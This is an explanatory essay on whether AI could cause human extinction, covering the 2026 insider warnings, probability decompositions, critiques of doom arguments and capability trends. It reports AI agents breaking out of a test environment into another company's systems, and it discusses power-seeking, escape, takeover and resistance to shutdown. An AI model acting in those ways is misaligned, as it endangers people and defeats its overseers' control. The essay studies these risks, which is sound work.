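# Is human extinction from AI a realistic risk?

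## The claim, its terms and how the debate reached the public

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think that advanced AI could cause the death of every human being. Others find this implausible, or think that nobody could ever show it to be likely. They had argued about it for decades, mostly among themselves, before the debate reached a mass audience in September 2026.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a thread on X he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later Forlini (2026) reported in *An ex-Anthropic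 researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the thread had over 150 million views.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10% "within the next decade", and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. According to Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger also wrote that the risk from present models is low. He was worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", which nobody has built.

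Neither of them offered new evidence about the danger. Forlini complained that Coxon named no project that a regulator could shut down and produced no emails or screenshots. Axios took the warnings seriously in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) but called them "impossible to validate or appraise". Some critics suspected marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with Coxon's departure. He said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he expected that the pressure to race would lead companies to do so later.

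The episode is good evidence that some senior people hold the belief, but weaker evidence that it is true. Staff at these companies see models before the public does, which gives their view of current systems some weight. Hubinger's figure concerns future systems, which insiders have to forecast like everyone else.

People who agreed about the danger still disagreed about what to do. Coxon thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve capabilities more slowly, but that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

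### How the systems work, and what the technical terms mean

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers feed it text and have it assign a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The error at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next word, so confidently predicting the wrong word produces a large error. An algorithm then adjusts all the numbers to make that error slightly smaller. After this is repeated over trillions of words, the model can continue almost any text.

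Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm strengthens whatever produced high scores. Developers choose the text and the scoring, but they do not write the model's behaviour line by line, so they test the model afterwards to find out how it behaves.

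*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) described such models as still "generally not that useful for assisting with practical tasks". That has changed, largely because of agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools and acting on their own between instructions. In practice, a program carries out each command the model writes and returns the result as new text, and the model then writes the next command. Agents can work like this for hours. In one case, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

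Alignment means making an AI system aim at what its developers and users intend, and a system that aims at something else is misaligned. Burden defines alignment more broadly, as behaving according to the values of some particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Under either definition, a system that faithfully serves a tyrant counts as aligned, so alignment alone does not make AI safe for everybody. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, adds that misalignment may not show until a system has more autonomy or capability than it had in testing.

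Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every kind of thinking, including planning and research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it similarly. Newspapers sometimes use a stricter definition. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, described a technology that could exceed the intelligence of all of humanity. The two definitions differ because a machine that outthinks any single person might still lose to several billion people who cooperate, have a head start and control the electricity supply.

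In recursive self-improvement, the process Hubinger named, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. Amodei wrote in September that this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic.

### Extinction, and the outcomes people confuse with it

Extinction means the death of every human being. It is one kind of existential catastrophe, which is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what its future could have been. Disempowerment is a lasting state in which humans live but no longer decide what happens to them. A takeover occurs when AI systems gain control over humanity against its will.

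Extinction and disempowerment are mutually exclusive end states, because disempowered people are still alive. A takeover is an event that could lead to either. Extinction could also happen without a takeover, for example if a group used AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone.

The term "existential catastrophe" is broader than "extinction", which is too narrow for some purposes. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, calls extinction a useful concept but finds that it leaves out cases that people who study these risks care about. Bostrom's original 2002 definition of an existential risk covered any outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*). This definition refers to intelligent life rather than human beings, a difference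 that decides the answer in one of the four cases below.

| Case | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? | Disempowerment? | Takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-caused disaster leaves a few thousand survivors | No | Only if humanity never recovers | Only if AI systems keep control of the survivors | Only if AI systems seized control |
| AI systems keep humans as pets | No | Yes, if it is permanent | Yes | Yes, unless people agreed to it |
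| People live in comfort but have no say | No | Depends on what one values | Yes | Only if it happened against their will |
| People willingly hand the world to AI successors and die out | Yes | Yes if "humanity" means humans; perhaps not on Bostrom's wording | Yes, until the last person dies | No |

The world has a little over eight billion people, so a disaster that killed 99.9999% of them would leave about eight thousand. It would be by far the worst event in history, but it would not be extinction unless the survivors were too scattered to have children, in which case extinction would follow within a lifetime. Whether it was an existential catastrophe would depend on what the survivors' descendants achieved over the following centuries, which nobody alive at the time could know. The distinction between killing nearly everyone and killing everyone matters to the argument because something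 able to do the first would not necessarily be able to find and kill the survivors.

AI systems that kept humans as pets would feed and house them and decide whether they could breed. Nobody would need to die, but if the arrangement were permanent, humanity would have only the futures the AI systems allowed. Most people would call that a catastrophe.

A harder case to classify is one in which people live long, pleasant lives, and perhaps still hold elections, but AI systems make every important decision. This is disempowerment, because the definition doesn't require suffering. Whether it is also an existential catastrophe depends on what makes a future good. Someone who thinks a good future consists mainly of happy lives will say that little has been lost, while someone who thinks people must govern themselves for the future to be worth much will say that nearly all of its value has been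 lost. No discovery about AI could settle this disagreement, because it is about values. There may not have been a takeover either, if people gradually handed over their decisions for convenience.

In the last case people debate the matter openly, decide that AI systems should succeed them, and stop having children. The last human dies of old age. That is extinction in the full sense, with no violence and no takeover. But the AI systems come from Earth and are intelligent, so on Bostrom's wording the thing that was supposed to survive has survived, and its potential may be intact. Two people could agree about every event in this story and still disagree about whether it was a disaster. (The word "willingly" also hides a problem. Eight billion people have never agreed on anything, and for those who objected the handover would look much like a takeover.)

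### How "doom" slides from one outcome to another

Public talk of "AI doom" moves between these outcomes, often within a single conversation. Hubinger wrote of AI killing all humans. Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on how to supervise advanced AI systems, backed Coxon the same night with the phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which also covers permanent disempowerment and perhaps more. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, expected that people who built superintelligence without better alignment would permanently lose control of it, in which case "most people could die". He was describing loss of control and possible mass death rather than extinction, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* still included his statement. Newport, a critic, changed Hubinger's "all humans" to "billions" in the headline *Anthropic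 Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*.

People in the field use "p(doom)" for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but they define the catastrophe differently and use different time spans. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Axios reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described the same 10% to 20% as the chance of "AI-driven catastrophe". Axios also listed Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

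Dates shift in the same way. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade without giving a probability, while Hubinger gave a probability for the next decade. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) combined the two timeframes, writing that Hubinger put the chance of extinction at over 10% "this decade". If Hubinger meant ten years, this shortens the period by more than half.

Both sides can gain from confusing extinction with disempowerment. A sceptic who shows how hard it would be to kill the last few thousand people has answered the claim about extinction, but not the one about disempowerment. Someone who shows that AI systems resist being switched off has given a reason to fear losing control of them, but needs a further argument to show that this would lead to extinction.

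### From a 1965 paper to a thread on X

The idea is much older than the companies. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up the theme in *Omni* magazine in 1983. In a 1993 essay that popularised the word "singularity", Vinge named physical human extinction as a possible result. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge at or beyond "the visionary fringe". Burden finds this scepticism perfectly reasonable, because nobody at the time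 had a formal theory or observations to support such claims.

Formal work on the risk began in the 2000s. Bostrom gathered much of it in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised and which brought the worry to readers outside the field. By then neural networks had started to improve quickly, and funding and researchers followed.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be made a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Hinton, Rees and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement's brevity helped to collect names, but DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that it did not explain what the risks were or how severe the signers thought them.

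On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They saw a real risk that AI development would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing it, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,224 signatures within a day or so and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

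The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought the omission was deliberate and wise, because people could sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, called it soft-pedalling. He suspected that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while many signers meant the end of humanity. The letter is weak support for Coxon's sweeping phrase about what "the people building AI" believe. According to a rough count that thezvi reprints, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, as did 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Not signing doesn't prove disbelief, but the statement that the signers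 endorsed was about control.

Six weeks later Coxon's thread reached a much larger audience than any of this. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, with a similar complaint about safety, had drawn 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about one million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to Hubinger's public agreement and partly to timing. Americans had turned against data centres during 2026, over electricity prices among other things, and were receptive to criticism of the companies that build them. Lichtenberg also points to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim starts to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so audience size is no reason to believe any of the three, or to believe Coxon over Leike or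 Sharma.

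## The argument laid out in premises

People who expect AI to cause human extinction usually rely on an argument with four premises:

1. AI will come to far exceed human abilities.
2. Such systems will have aims that clash with human aims.
3. They will seek power in order to achieve those aims.
4. Humans will fail to stop them, and will die.

The version in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* has nearly the same steps, but it ends with AI systems controlling the future in ways that are bad for people in the long run, which could happen without anyone dying. The endings differ because the fourth premise above combines two claims. The first is that if capable systems with clashing aims seek power and humans fail to stop them, humans lose control of their future (disempowerment). The second, which extinction also requires, is that the systems would then kill everyone,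 deliberately or as a side effect.

A system that seeks power wouldn't necessarily kill people. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a system could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling people useful goods and services. Developers might also train away a system's willingness to hurt people without training away its pursuit of power. But killing could be useful to such a system if humans threatened its plans or competed with it for resources.

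Refuting any one premise defeats the argument, but AI could still cause extinction in other ways, for example if people used it to design a pathogen.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to predict what they could do with power over people.

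Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true. The last two columns show what happens if every number except the final one moves by 15 percentage points.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | 15 points lower | 15 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 65% | 95% |
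| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 25% | 55% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 50% | 80% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 25% | 55% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 95% |
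| **All six** | **5.1%** | | **1.0%** | **17%** |

Carlsmith put the premise about incentives at 80% because he thought collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the work just as well. He was torn on how difficult alignment would be. Developers choose systems by how they behave on tests, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives, but penalising visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. He thought a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, was still far short of the disempowerment of humanity, and that people would by then have had warnings and good reasons to act on them.

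Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%, but small changes to them can change the result a lot. The products of the low and high columns differ by a factor of eighteen, although no number in either column is more than 15 percentage points from the original. Carlsmith ran a similar test with his own low and high guesses and got results from about 1% to about 40%. He admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He was also generally suspicious of forecasts this specific, and noted that the people he talked to most about the subject mostly already worried about it.

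In a May 2022 note, he raised the total to more than 10% but did not specify which premises' probabilities he had changed. AI progress since then bears mainly on the first two premises. Someone who now treats both as certain and keeps his probabilities for the other four gets a total of about 10%.

None of these figures is a probability of extinction. The last premise is a judgement that a future in which AI systems took power from humans against their will would be far worse than it could have been, and this could be true even if all eight billion people survived. Someone who thought that half of such futures would end with everybody dead would multiply the 5.1% by 0.5, giving a probability of extinction of about 2.6%.

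### Does multiplying many steps mislead?

The multiplication is valid because the chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A times the chance of B given A. Critics object to how people choose the numbers.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky criticizes a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets put the chance at 74%, and Trump won. Yudkowsky thought that people who reason this way underestimate how much success in the early stages should raise their estimates for the later ones. He thought they also overlook alternative routes and favor moderate probabilities, so that a long enough list of stages will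 make anything look unlikely.

Correlation between steps can greatly change the chance that they all happen. Suppose two steps each look 50% likely. If they are unrelated, both happen 25% of the time. If they share a cause, such as governments handling new technology badly, both may happen nearly 50% of the time.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares applied the criticism to the 5% figure. A person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. The 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the format. To show how much the format matters, he split survival into steps instead. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously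 and competently. Someone might give these conditions moderate-looking probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argued that some claims really do have many parts, and that the skill is in identifying them correctly. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities of the parts. He accepted some of the criticism, and said he had been thinking about revising the disempowerment premise because a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage from rogue AI is more likely than average to go on to lose control. But he saw little connection between how hard alignment is and how soon powerful AI arrives, and he doubted that the routes he had left out accounted for anything close to half the risk.

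People can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate the risk. A story about how AI takes over may feel more convincing with every added detail, even though each detail is one more thing that has to happen. A story with ten steps that are each 90% likely, given the ones before, has only a 35% chance of coming true as told. Listing many separate routes to disaster can also inflate an estimate, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* notes. Max Harms, an alignment researcher who agrees with Yudkowsky about the danger, gives an example of how it can be overstated. Someone who assigns humanity a modest-sounding 99% chance of surviving each of the next hundred years will conclude that it has a 63% chance of dying out in that time.

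Harms was replying to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had recently reached 2.6% in five stages. The blogger gave a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that nobody shuts them down after a near miss, and 80% that they can then defeat humanity. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had avoided it by assuming at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. Harms thought that saying so was not enough. If two safeguards have already failed, something has gone badly wrong, and whatever it was would probably weaken the third.

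Decomposition may have a better record than its critics suggest. A comment under Yudkowsky's post quotes a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used the technique all the time.

Multiplying probabilities also explains less of the disagreement than the argument about the method implies. Carlsmith published a shorter version with three premises: that such systems become possible, that alignment is much harder than misalignment, and that misaligned systems then cause an existential catastrophe. He gave these 65%, 35% and 20%, and multiplied them to get about 5%. Soares multiplied the same three premises at 85%, 95% and 95%, and got about 77%. Of this seventeenfold gap, their different estimates for the date of powerful AI account for a factor of 1.3, for the difficulty of alignment 2.7, and for the chance that misaligned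 systems cause a catastrophe nearly 5. Soares could reply that the fallacy made Carlsmith's later numbers so moderate. That may be right, but to show that they should be 95%, he needs reasons to think that alignment is very hard and that humanity would respond badly, which are claims about the world rather than about the method.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a conditional claim instead of multiplying probabilities: if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like present techniques and present understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book doesn't forecast precisely when that might happen. On its website, MIRI is slightly more cautious and calls extinction the "most likely outcome". In *Book Review*, a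 reviewer who otherwise agrees with the book would add "probably" before "dies".

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security site Lawfare, Kraus (2025) lays out the argument as follows. Engineers grow AI systems rather than designing them, and nobody can tell how a model will behave by looking at its billions of numbers. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to behave as if it wants things, much as a chess program behaves as if it wants to win. Its goals may have little to do with what its trainers rewarded, just as evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, yet humans came to crave ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for people and would easily defeat them.

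This argument differs in form from Carlsmith's. Yudkowsky and Soares think almost every path from superintelligence leads to human extinction, so they see no need to say which one the world will take. They tell a long story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants, but only as an illustration. Because their argument doesn't depend on this story, it avoids the objection that detailed stories are improbable. But they have to show that nearly all the paths end in extinction, which is a lot to show.

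*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the magazine The Argument, finds that the book defends three premises: that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The review finds that the book mostly assumes two others: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that just answers questions well and has no long-term goals, and that waiting for further warning signs makes no sense.

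The reviewer accepts that a superintelligence could win, and compares human plans to contain one to five-year-olds' plans to raid the cookies. But the reviewer finished the book as unsure as before about whether developers can shape what an AI wants. Current systems misbehave in bizarre ways, but they always answer "4" when asked for 2+2, so training does make some behaviour reliable. The reviewer thinks the most serious disagreement is over whether a superintelligence needs long-term goals, since many people imagine just a much better ChatGPT. That would be more reassuring if companies planned to stop there, but they are spending billions of dollars on agents that can work like employees, because customers will pay for them.

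Kraus thinks the book leaves three questions unsettled:

- **How hard is alignment?** Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems, where small errors can be fatal and hard to fix. Kraus replies that other analogies point the other way. Nuclear weapons descend from explosives, while superintelligence would descend from comparatively harmless chat assistants. Evolution had no engineer who could pause it, run tests and make changes. And fairly capable AI systems might help to align their successors before any of them is dangerous.
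- **Would a misaligned AI win?** Intelligence isn't the same as power. Every obstacle that Sable gets past is a place where tighter security at AI companies or biology laboratories might have stopped it. By the time a superintelligence exists there could be billions of other capable AI agents, and aligning them imperfectly might be enough to keep them from joining it.
- **What happens first?** In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and there is no meaningful AI regulation anywhere. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a clean break between systems too weak to be dangerous and the first system that could kill everyone, so that methods tested on the former would fail on the latter. Kraus sees no proof that such a break will occur.

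Later events bear on part of the last question. In November 2026, researchers proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI. By then, OpenAI had disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, over 1,300 people at AI companies had signed a letter about losing control, and Coxon's thread had reached a huge audience. This is some evidence for Kraus, since the world did not reach this point unaware of the risk. It is weaker evidence that the world will act in time, because capabilities kept advancing after each of these warnings.

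Harms defends the book but concedes something close to Kraus's main point. He writes that the book is a short introduction for the general public, and that any reader without expertise who finishes it about as pessimistic as its authors is probably making a mistake.

### How humanity might survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) reduces the argument to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one of these must be false, and the paper describes four main ways that could happen. By "destroy" it means extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. AI systems that governed humans but left them free in their private lives would not count as destroying humanity.

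| Survival story | What it denies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: the science proves too hard | AI becomes extremely powerful | AI keeps improving, and could help to improve itself |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research | AI becomes extremely powerful | Each country and company gains by continuing |
| Alignment: the systems have no goal that requires destroying people | Powerful AI destroys humanity | Competition for resources and control |
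| Oversight: people can detect and disable dangerous systems | Powerful AI destroys humanity | Safeguards fail occasionally, and the stakes last for ever |

A technical plateau short of superintelligence would not necessarily prevent extinction, because millions of AI systems with human-level abilities could still be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and controlled the weapons.

Cappelen and colleagues think the most likely trigger for a cultural plateau is an accident that people clearly blame on AI. The Hindenburg disaster ended the airship industry, and Three Mile Island did great damage to nuclear power. But cars kill over a million people a year, and nobody has banned them. No ban on a technology has yet lasted a thousand years, either.

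Survival by alignment only requires AI systems to be indifferent to people, not good or friendly. They might be indifferent, perhaps, because they care only about obscure mathematics. But they would still need electricity and computer chips that people also want, and they might resist human attempts to control them. Even if an indifferent AI left for space, companies would then build one that stayed and was useful.

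The case against oversight depends heavily on how long oversight has to work. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, over which small risks add up. If safeguards left a one-in-a-thousand chance of destruction each year, humanity would have about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years but a 98% chance of lasting 20. Their objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that oversight can keep humanity safe permanently, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it can do so for the next few decades.

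They treat the four stories as layers of protection, as in the Swiss cheese model of accidents, so disaster happens only if all four fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of working given that the earlier ones failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 90% per layer it is 0.01%, and at 10% it is about 66%. A sceptic who calls the risk negligible therefore has to be very confident in at least one story, or fairly confident in several. This is a useful thing to demand of people who dismiss the risk, because they then have to say what they expect to happen.

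But this estimate also multiplies probabilities, so the dispute about Carlsmith applies to it too. Soares would expect an answer like 6.25% from anyone moderately unsure about four steps. The layers may also fail together, because a race intense enough to prevent a ban would also push companies to rush their work on alignment and oversight.

The stories call for different policies, and some of these conflict. Anyone counting on alignment has a reason to treat AI systems well, so that they have less cause to fight humans, while anyone counting on oversight should invest in ways to detect and disable them. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a case where preventing an accident backfires. In 2030, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Nobody is alarmed enough to halt development, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.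 Rather than letting accidents happen, they suggest preparing to use any accident or near miss as grounds for a ban, and to hold the whole industry responsible rather than one careless company.

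## Will AI come to far exceed human abilities?

People often confuse the claim that AI will far exceed human abilities with two others: that AI will match human experts at most thinking work, and that it will improve itself faster and faster. The argument that AI could cause human extinction depends on the first claim. Self-improvement is probably the quickest way to reach that level, but human researchers might also get there at their usual pace. AI might match experts and then stop improving at about the level of the best humans. It could also speed up its own development before it matched experts at most things, because AI research consists largely of programming and running experiments, and a system could be very good at those while still being poor at other expert work, such as law.

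### How close AI is to matching experts

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure. It pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the tasks take humans, at which that chance is 50%.

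The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

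METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. By 2026 METR's tasks were too easy to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, so it added harder ones. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons had reached up to 27 hours and were doubling about every 3.6 months.

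Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten each year. If that continued, the best public model in November 2027 would succeed half the time at software projects that take a person nearly seven weeks. By November 2028, the best model would succeed half the time at projects that take a person about sixteen months.

The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size equals only about four months of progress.

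But multiplying task length by the same factor does not add the same difficulty each time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but not the growth since March 2025, which has all been on longer tasks.

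A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. They come with clear instructions, a computer can score them, and they require no knowledge of a particular workplace. METR itself compares an eight-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in eight hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work were also growing tenfold a year, they would lag by only about a year and a half. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October, so the gap is widening.

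AI also does worse where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies can use reinforcement learning most easily in these fields, because a program can check the answers. In mathematics, AI has already solved famous problems that no human had solved. Similar progress in management, strategy or politics is much less certain, because feedback there is slow and people disagree about what counts as a good answer.

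### The faster fall in pretraining loss

Time horizons measure finished models, whereas pretraining loss is the average error a model makes when predicting text before any further training. OpenAI also published its record of pretraining loss in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed that companies use this measure to compare models and agree on safety standards, but acknowledged that publishing the figures would help competitors.

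GPT-3.5 had an error of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with an error of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 37%, 40% and 47% respectively. These differences are small compared with the change in what the models can do, and nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of error.

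OpenAI measured the error of 13 models on code it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

A sevenfold acceleration in one measure does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the error hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved greatly in those three years through later stages of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own record in response, also notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet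 mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested in December that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could explain why two broader indexes of ability show no similar acceleration.

The steep fall may also be a one-off. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. The record is good evidence that pretraining at OpenAI is improving again, but it cannot show how long the improvement will last or whether AI caused it.

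### How AI could improve itself

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI helps with the research that produces better AI. Whether progress speeds up depends on how much faster each new system works and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

Suppose AI does all the research, each round doubles how fast AI works, and the first round takes twelve months. The table shows how long five rounds would take if each one needed less or more work than the one before. In every row, AI ends up working 32 times as fast as at the start.

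| Work needed, compared with the previous round | Length of each round, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less | 12, 4.8, 1.9, 0.8, 0.3 | 20 months |
| 50% more | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1, 3.8 | 37 months |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5, 60.8 | 13 years |

Progress can therefore speed up even if research gets harder. It slows down only if each round needs more than twice as much work as the last, because each round doubles the speed.

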